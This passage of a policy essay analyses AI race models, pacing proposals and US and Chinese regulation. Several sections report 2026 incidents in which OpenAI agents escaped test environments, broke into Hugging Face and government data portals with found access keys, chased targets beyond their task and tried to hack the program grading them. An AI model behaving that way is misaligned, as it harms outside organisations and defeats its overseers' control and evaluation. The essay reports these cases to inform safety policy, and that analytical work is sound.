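Between the two thresholds, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With C = 1 and W = 0.7, for example, one country's payoffs are:

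| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| This country races | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Both countries would rather pause together than race together, and neither would gain by breaking a joint pause. But a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". When C is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome ("Preemption"), and when C is high enough, each country pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

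In a fourth situation, "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. A lead alone can cause this. If one country has an advantage of 0.15 and the other numbers in the last example stay the same, that country would win 73 percent of the time if both paused. By racing alone, the laggard can cut that to 50 percent and raise its own payoff from 0.49 to 0.50. Even then, the frontrunner does slightly better by pausing (0.55 against 0.54). Two equal countries would both have paused, but with this lead the laggard races, which leaves a 7.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

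A longer lead gives the frontrunner more reason to be careful and the laggard less. Roussel and colleagues stress that the temptation to sprint is greatest when countries are evenly matched. In their formulas, however, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable over the widest range of values when capacity is equal. Catching up with a rival could therefore help or prevent an agreement, depending on whether each side believes the other will stick to it. Lowering W, for instance by credibly promising the loser a share of the benefits, would make a pause easier whatever the gap between the two countries.

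The model makes pausing look better than it probably would be. In the model, a country that pauses runs no risk of its own and can still win, so "pause" means slow and careful development. Nobody would win during an actual ban. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys that asked AI researchers about catastrophic outcomes in general, not about how much a racing country adds to the risk. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations somebody always builds it, and σ only makes it harder to predict who.

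C is the hardest quantity to measure. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the model's outcome depends on how leaders weigh that cost against W, and they may also come to fear defeat more.

### What people do in a race

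Real people do not calculate like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play rival technology companies. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made after the first round by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and a tie split it. But a winner also risked a "setback" that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen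 Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The experimenters registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. A player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, didn't predict unsafe choices either. Players facing a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference. But the experimenters added that group later and recruited a much larger share of it from South Africa, so the difference may not be due to the lower risk alone.

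They then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The strongest was that players copied each other. A player who had chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of switching to about 65 percent.

The effect named in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because players usually got ahead by choosing Unsafe.

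The experiment is thus better evidence that rivals copy each other's recklessness than that falling behind makes them reckless. Copying also matters more for policy. If governments behave the same way, one side's visible corner-cutting would make the other less careful. Neither a lead nor equal capacity would prevent this, but a rule that kept both sides from starting to cut corners might. The small effect of the maximum risk also suggests that warnings about danger may not be enough to slow a race, although these players risked only their own winnings, while an AI catastrophe would also hit the side that had been careful.

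### Shared danger and the prize for winning

When a disaster would hurt everyone, each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much this speeds up a race and how much the prize for winning does. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but a company that goes slower than its rivals is less likely to win a large commercial prize.

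Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company accepts it. If one rule set the pace for all three companies, they would gain from delay as long as each month lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the cost of getting their profits later. A company deciding alone counts only the third of the hazard that falls on itself, so its threshold is three times as high, at 0.75 points. The chance of taking the prize from the others raises the threshold to 8.3 points, so a company refuses delays that would be well worth it for the three together.

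| Situation | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the unlimited common rule, the others would cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three.

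Making companies devote more compute to safety helps less than one might expect if nothing limits their speed. When Gan raises the safety share of each company's compute from 5 to 25 percent, the companies respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

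These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the prize so that companies would spend half their compute on the race. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the prize explains less of the difference. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no prize is strong enough to make companies spend that half. Gan also leaves out what customers would gain from having better AI sooner. Including that gain would favour a faster pace than 69 months.

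The finding about the number of competitors is a problem for industrial expansion. A government that builds up a new national champion adds a competitor, and in Gan's model each company then races harder. When Gan assumes that each company adds its own risk, some may slow down, but the total danger still rises with the number of companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also finds that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the danger reverses once the number of firms passes a critical point. A government would therefore need to know which side of that point its industry was on to predict how subsidies would affect safety.

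Gan also finds that companies would slow down voluntarily if all of them published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead and each would face the full danger of its own work. This argument for equalising capacity is unusual because it relies on removing the prize for being first. The finding applies within one country. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also see the published discoveries, and companies could keep their best work secret.

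### Hidden capabilities and trust

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and keep to it, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks a promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed whenever they like. Restraint can then sustain itself, because each firm knows that speeding up would set off a race.

In their model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Safety research moves forward at a speed g, as a fraction of a firm's top speed. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a danger, h, of a disaster that ends both firms. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research. What happens depends on how large the danger is:

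- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and no promise to pace can hold.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

The lower limit is what a firm gains by racing when its rival keeps up, and the upper limit is what it gives up by slowing down when its rival won't. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, each firm gets a payoff of 0.40 if both slow down and 0.34 if both race. But if one firm will race regardless, the other does better to race too.

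If faster safety research raised g to 0.8 and h stayed the same, the limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and all-out racing would no longer be stable. A government could pay for such research, as Scharre recommends, without any agreement.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see a firm's progress only after a delay. In the same example, a firm gets 0.40 from pacing. If it breaks away, it gets 0.34 if its rival notices at once and 0.42 if the rival never notices, so once the delay is long enough, the firm does better by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator inside each company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In their model, this widens the range in which pacing holds, but even full openness can't make it hold when the danger is below the lower limit.

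This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two models deal with different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms see whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can respond to what they see. For an agreement to bind both sides, each must be able to tell whether the other is complying. The agreement might work better if they could check compliance without revealing exactly how capable they were.

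Openness alone is not enough if the parties distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, neither firm stops and disaster is certain. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or never. In that case, better monitoring can backfire at first, because each firm then loses little by waiting until the other has stopped. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

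Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing also qualifies the case for a healthy lead. A firm that is ahead may slow down and let its rival catch up, but only if the danger is high enough and safety research isn't too far behind. When safety research lags badly, the leader prefers to keep racing and protect its advantage.

### Firms and volunteers are not states

These results may not apply to governments, which are neither companies nor people playing a 20-minute game for a few pounds. Fudenberg and Koh claim only that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. The objection is strongest for the numbers, because nobody has measured α, β, W or C for a government, and there is no reason to expect the danger thresholds for two firms to fit two superpowers.

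The same underlying trade-off appears in a model of competition between countries in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022). Progress is partly random, and a laggard can overtake the leader. In each period, the competitors choose between using the technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. Here, too, the choice depends partly on how hostile the competitors are.

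A government is responsible for its whole population, so it should take into account far more of the harm from a catastrophe than a company that stands to lose only its profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms considered these wider losses. But governments also face elections and internal power struggles, and Roussel and colleagues accept that these can lead governments to make short-term choices that go against their country's long-term interest.

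Military rivalry is also closer to zero-sum, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model means raising β towards α. If β in the example rose from 1 to 1.8, the danger needed to sustain pacing would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, because two states that race side by side gain almost nothing. The danger needed to rule out racing would stay at 1. Hostile states would therefore have more to gain from an agreement than companies do, but between those two levels of danger they could just as easily end up in a race.

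None of these models includes war or sabotage, which Rendall and colleagues fear when one state is about to pull decisively ahead. This omission matters most for policies that widen a lead, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a long lead calms the race only if the follower cannot attack or sabotage the leader.

The experiment's results need even more caution, because behaviour in such a game depends heavily on who is playing. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game with two to five players. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often still responded differently to their opponents and to being ahead or behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race. Governments, which decide slowly and with advisers, might differ from volunteers at least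 as much as the models differed from one another. The experiment with volunteers shows that people can start copying a rival's recklessness without any history of hostility, but it doesn't show how often governments would.

A national legislature can impose a common rule on competing companies that would not keep it voluntarily, but no authority can impose one on Washington and Beijing. A limit on both governments would hold only if each preferred keeping it to starting a race. That preference depends on whether each can verify the other's compliance and on what it expects the other to do.

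## Domestic regulation and the fear of falling behind

Opponents of domestic AI rules argue that they would slow a country's own companies but not their foreign rivals. When Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it did not become law. AI companies use the same reasoning. OpenAI warned the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law that would override them.

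Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects these examples and calls the reasoning behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its advocates hold that each extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could, so a state should win first and write the rules afterwards. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, agrees that AI matters for security. He asks whether deregulation would deliver that security, and answers that it would only if three premises were all true:

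- A temporary burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
- Rules slow development enough to matter.
- Reaching the frontier first brings more security than the missing safeguards cost.

### Does a lead last?

Abiri's main evidence is how quickly Chinese developers caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Yet the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted nearly twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024.

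He gives several reasons why money and chips did not preserve the lead. Training a model to match OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about a tenth of that in 2022. Developers released 66 percent of new foundation models (large general-purpose ones) openly in 2023. Researchers also take their know-how with them when they change jobs, and 47 percent of the top researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China.

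But his figures end in February 2025, and the gap has not closed since. If it had kept shrinking at the same rate on Chatbot Arena, Chinese models would have taken the lead by about May of that year. Instead, they were still roughly half a year behind in 2026. Even China Daily's figure of around 3 percent, which may come from different tests, is no smaller than Abiri's. Part of the earlier narrowing probably came from easy tests, which hide the gap.

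The best defence of the premise is that a lead can last even if no single advance stays exclusive. American companies lose each advantage within months but keep producing new ones, helped by capital, chips and customers who find it expensive to switch. A six-month lead may also matter more than it used to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If that continues, the leader could advance much further in six months than it did in 2024, when Abiri's data showed rivals catching up so quickly.

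But a lasting American lead supports the case for deregulation only if the extra speed from having fewer rules sustains that lead. The United States already had its advantage in chips and investment before President Trump repealed his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, and it would keep most of that advantage under moderate rules.

### How much do rules slow development?

Companies complain of compliance costs, delays and the loss of talent to countries with fewer rules. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 percent of British technology founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. He concedes that badly designed rules can be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

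Against this, Abiri cites cases in which rules and innovation went together, but few of them concern AI development. IBM says it cut the time needed to clear data for use in AI by about 60 percent after adopting common standards on where data comes from, but these were industry standards rather than regulations. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox" won authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. A sandbox is therefore faster than ordinary regulation, but it may still be slower than no regulation. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence on AI rules, although the investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

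His pharmaceutical example could also support the other side. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave it better procedures and let it charge companies fees. That is a great improvement for drug companies, but a ten-month wait for an AI company would use up the whole American lead.

China offers a more relevant test. Since August 2023 its companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering certain AI services to the public, while American companies have faced no comparable national requirement. Chinese developers still closed most of the gap on Abiri's measures over the next eighteen months. They might have caught up faster without the rules, but it's hard to believe the rules held them back much. Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, blames Europe's technology gap less on its digital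 rules than on fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

How much a rule slows AI development depends mostly on what it delays. A safety test before public release may reduce a company's revenue, but its researchers can keep using the new model internally. A limit on the computing power a company may use for research slows the research itself. Most existing rules are closer to the safety test, so the fear of falling behind is a weak objection to regulation in general. It is a much stronger objection to pacing, which slows development on purpose.

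### What does the lead buy?

The third premise has a long history in the study of war. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a great imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side needn't fight to get what it wants and the weaker side would be foolish to try. A 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, holds that the first country to lead in AI would gain advantages that compound. On this view, a few accidents are acceptable if the country ends up able to deter everyone else.

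Abiri replies that many safeguards protect the country that adopts them, whatever its rivals do. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then to spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and finally to produce AI that nobody can control. If a government makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, a terrorist on its territory will find it harder to build a pathogen, even if China has no such law. The protection is incomplete, since the same terrorist could download an open-weight model from abroad, but removing the screening would not increase the country's lead over China in AI.

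A lead is also worth less if a rival can steal it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" unless laboratories can protect it. A foreign state could copy a trained model or a company's methods, or train its own model on the outputs of an American one. Laboratories are not on course to withstand such a state, according to 2024 research by the RAND Corporation that Parrack cites. Slowing development as a safeguard would give them time to improve their security and so protect the lead.

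### The incidents of 2026 and the case for pacing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Parrack lists other cases. The agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board. They pulled data from the US Census Bureau with access keys they had found online, and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. In Australia, they gained access to a parks app in New South Wales and to a portal for Medicare statistics that was closed to the public. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

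Haste seems to have contributed to the episode. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's agents began hacking outside systems. Nothing in the account suggests that fear of China was the reason. The episode still bears on Abiri's third premise, because an American company's agents went after American government data with no foreign adversary involved.

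Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration he sees in AI research. He stresses that the agents in the attack went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is one executive's judgement, and it assumes that abilities grow quickly while alignment does not improve. His claim that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, is easier to check and counts more strongly against the idea that only one company was careless.

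He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His September essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

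At the end of November he followed this with an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must submit to testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside them.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace frontier development more generally.

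The speed limit, the most concrete of the measures to slow companies down, would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has so far set itself a wait of 14 days. Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 shows that even a company that favours pacing will slow down only so far while its competitors remain free to continue.

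Amodei still opposes stopping development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he also supports letting US states adopt stricter rules than Congress does in most areas, and keeping AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every AI law.

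Some critics distrust Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its head proposed slowing it. A company in the lead may well favor a rule that keeps every competitor in its current position. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but it doesn't show that a law would be wrong. Mowshowitz, by contrast, considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little gain in other companies copying them.

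OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a different proposal that same week. According to The Next Web, they want laboratories to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The suggested measure is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Using perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. This can make a model better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay below the agreed limit while its models became more dangerous.

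### What binds and what is voluntary

The US government's main response to the incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" means AI in the accord, because President Trump prefers the term. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority, admit outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review the results.

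Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", but Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Gan points out that the accord also does not limit the speed of AI development.

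The rules that bind American companies come mainly from the states, and Duball finds that they focus on chatbots and automated decisions. An exception is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers developers of the most capable models but requires disclosure rather than a slower pace. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The proposal was not in force in July 2026.

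| Measure | Who is covered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's evaluators, 14-day wait and training delay | Anthropic | Voluntary |
| Amodei's five principles | American frontier companies | Proposal |
| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Laboratories that agree to them | Proposal |
| State laws on chatbots and automated decisions | Companies that offer or use them | Binding |
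| California's frontier AI act | Developers of the most capable models | Binding |

Courts may impose some of the restraint on AI companies that Congress has not. A class-action suit over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law on computer access, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic told investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its own products. The prospect of damages gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts award damages only after the harm, and damages are of little use against a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

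### Weak rules in the wrong place

Rules for those who use AI may be politically easier than rules for those who build it, but they can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a creator that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. A regulator first announces the minimum safety level each must meet. The two firms then agree how to share the revenue, the creator builds its model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add.

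A simple numerical example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the finished product earns 4 for every unit of safety and the two firms split this equally, so each gets 2 per unit. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, because beyond that, extra safety would cost it more than the 2 per unit it would earn. The product has a safety level of 2, and each firm makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

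The regulator could require the finished product to reach a safety level of 1.8 but set no minimum for the creator. If the creator then adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 1.8 units or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a small profit. The creator earns 3.6 without spending anything, up from 3 before, and the product is less safe than it was with no rule.

| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
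|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product at least 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Creator at least 1.1, finished product at least 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 for the finished product alone reduces safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one slightly above 2 raises safety but leaves nearly all the profit to the creator. Suitable standards for both firms improve safety and increase both firms' profits, because each can rely on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues find that regulating the finished product alone can backfire in a wide range of settings, provided the creator would have invested something in safety without the rule and the specialist was making a profit.

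The United States is close to the risky arrangement, with binding state rules for many uses of AI and mostly voluntary promises from the companies that build it. The model probably understates the problem in one respect. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them, before any specialist had received a product, so a rule for specialists would not have covered the accident. But the model doesn't include a foreign rival, and a single number for safety can't represent the difference between a rude chatbot and an agent that hacks government websites.

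### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks how much it would set back the United States in its competition with China. In Parrack's version of pacing, laboratories devote less of their compute to research than they could but continue to sell and use AI. Parrack argues that the United States can accept this slowdown in research because its main advantage is in compute. It has about nine times as much compute as China and a lead of several years, while its lead in research is only a few months.

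Rushing AI development also saves less time than it seems to. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and at least some of these setbacks resulted from its safety failures. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay is short by comparison.

The more important claim is that American laboratories can do research faster than Chinese ones on the same terms. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets it run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks, so Parrack estimates that the laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast, not 3.5 times. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, the two figures suggest how speed would change if the laboratory used less compute for research:

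| Share of its compute the American laboratory uses for research | Research compute, relative to the Chinese laboratory | Research speed, relative to the Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |

Even if the Chinese laboratory uses all its compute for research, as assumed in the table, the American one could devote 43 percent of its own to safety, security and customers and still progress faster. It could match the Chinese laboratory's speed with less than a third of its own compute.

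Amodei's speed limit would also look tolerable. Suppose a laboratory produced a new frontier model every 180 days and all research stopped during the proposed wait. A 60-day wait would reduce its speed from 1.9 times China's pace to about 1.3 times, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to 0.95 times. In reality, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

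Recent history gives a reason to doubt the 1.9 estimate. If American laboratories had been working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead would have grown by nearly eleven months a year, yet it is still only about half a year. Parrack might answer that the estimate applies to research done largely by AI, which has only just begun. Copying is another likely explanation, because a follower that learns from the leader's models doesn't need to match its research. But a country that depends on copying would find it hard to overtake a leader that had slowed down, because once it closed the gap it would have to discover the next step for itself.

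Compute also determines how much AI a country can put to work. If their AI were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including many to defend against cyberattacks. Parrack expects the ratio to rise to about 17 if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount. If China had 1 unit of compute and the United States had 9, each would spend 0.5 on research, leaving 0.5 and 8.5 for AI workers. This assumes that only one American laboratory matches the Chinese effort. If four did so separately, the ratio would still be 14.

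Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies remained divided. An American laboratory with one-ninth of all American compute would match such a project, and one with a fifth would have 1.8 times as much. So pooling would sharply narrow the American advantage, though not necessarily end it, and the effect would be greatest if American compute were spread thinly over many companies. China has not pooled its compute so far, but a visible American slowdown might give it a reason to try.

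Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. This is a serious weakness, because the whole calculation depends on the gap in compute. Even today's ratio is uncertain. If Epoch AI's highest estimate of chip smuggling is right, China has nearly 50% more compute than under its middle estimate, and the ratio falls to about six to one. Amodei accepts that his approach depends on export controls, and wants to keep them in place while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also supports three bills, two of which, judging by their names, concern chips and the oversight of AI.

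The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Estimates of that lead run from about four to nine months. If the government believed it was nine months ahead and gave up six, but the lead was really four, the country would be two months behind. At 1.9 times China's speed, it could catch up in a little over two months. But Parrack's estimate holds only for countries with equally capable AI. If China's AI researchers were better by then, recursive self-improvement might let it pull away before American laboratories caught up. A slowdown would therefore be much safer if the government could measure the lead accurately and reverse course quickly.

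The United States appears able to slow AI development moderately without falling behind, as long as it keeps its advantage in compute. This conclusion doesn't extend to China or Europe, which have no such advantage.

### China's own rules and warnings

China had had binding rules on generative AI for well over a year when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Yet American opponents of regulation often describe China as a country that lets its companies do as they like. When R1 came out, Sacks wrote that the Biden administration had burdened American firms without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not."

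China's Interim Measures of July 2023 require companies to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Baidu waited about six months for approval to release its chatbot, Ernie Bot. The process then became faster. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect, and companies had registered 346 services by March 2025.

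Beijing has also adjusted its rules to stay competitive. The draft measures would have required all providers to obtain a licence in advance and guarantee the accuracy of their models' output, but the final version dropped both requirements. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri sees the same Regulation Sacrifice in both capitals, although China relaxed only the rules that slowed companies down and kept its political controls.

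The measures apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train a powerful model, use it internally to build a better one, or adapt it for the army without being subject to them. The measures show that China is willing to regulate AI companies strictly, but they would do little to prevent an accident like OpenAI's, which happened during testing.

Beijing may be moving towards broader rules. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These standards could cover training and internal testing, depending on how officials write them. In the same month the Communist Party journal Qiushi published the essay that warned of an intelligence explosion. The essay also said that frontier models already show signs of escaping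 human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

An essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and legislative plans may take years to become law. Still, both are some evidence against the claim that China would ignore the dangers of AI whatever America did. They are also consistent with a government that wanted America to slow down first.

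### Restraint that a rival cannot see

If Congress passed Amodei's five principles and American companies obeyed them, Chinese officials could read the law, but they couldn't easily tell how much compute each laboratory was using for research or whether it was secretly using a new model during the waiting period. From outside, they would see the same data centres as before. Under Parrack's version of pacing, compute no longer used for research would be available for other purposes. Chinese officials might therefore also see more AI at work in the economy and, if needed, the armed forces, and if they were already worried, they could interpret this as a build-up.

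Embedded evaluators would help with part of this problem because they could tell American companies and their government whether each laboratory was keeping to the rules. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness makes restraint easier to sustain. But Beijing would have little reason to trust American evaluators working under American law, and even less if Washington was tightening export controls at the same time. Amodei presents pacing as a way to make AI safe without giving up the American lead, and that plan would not make a Chinese leader feel secure.

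Restraint can be worthwhile even when rivals can't see it. Stopping an American AI agent from hacking into hospital systems protects patients whether or not China knows about it, and preventing a catastrophe spares both countries. This is the best argument for domestic rules because it doesn't depend on how a rival responds.

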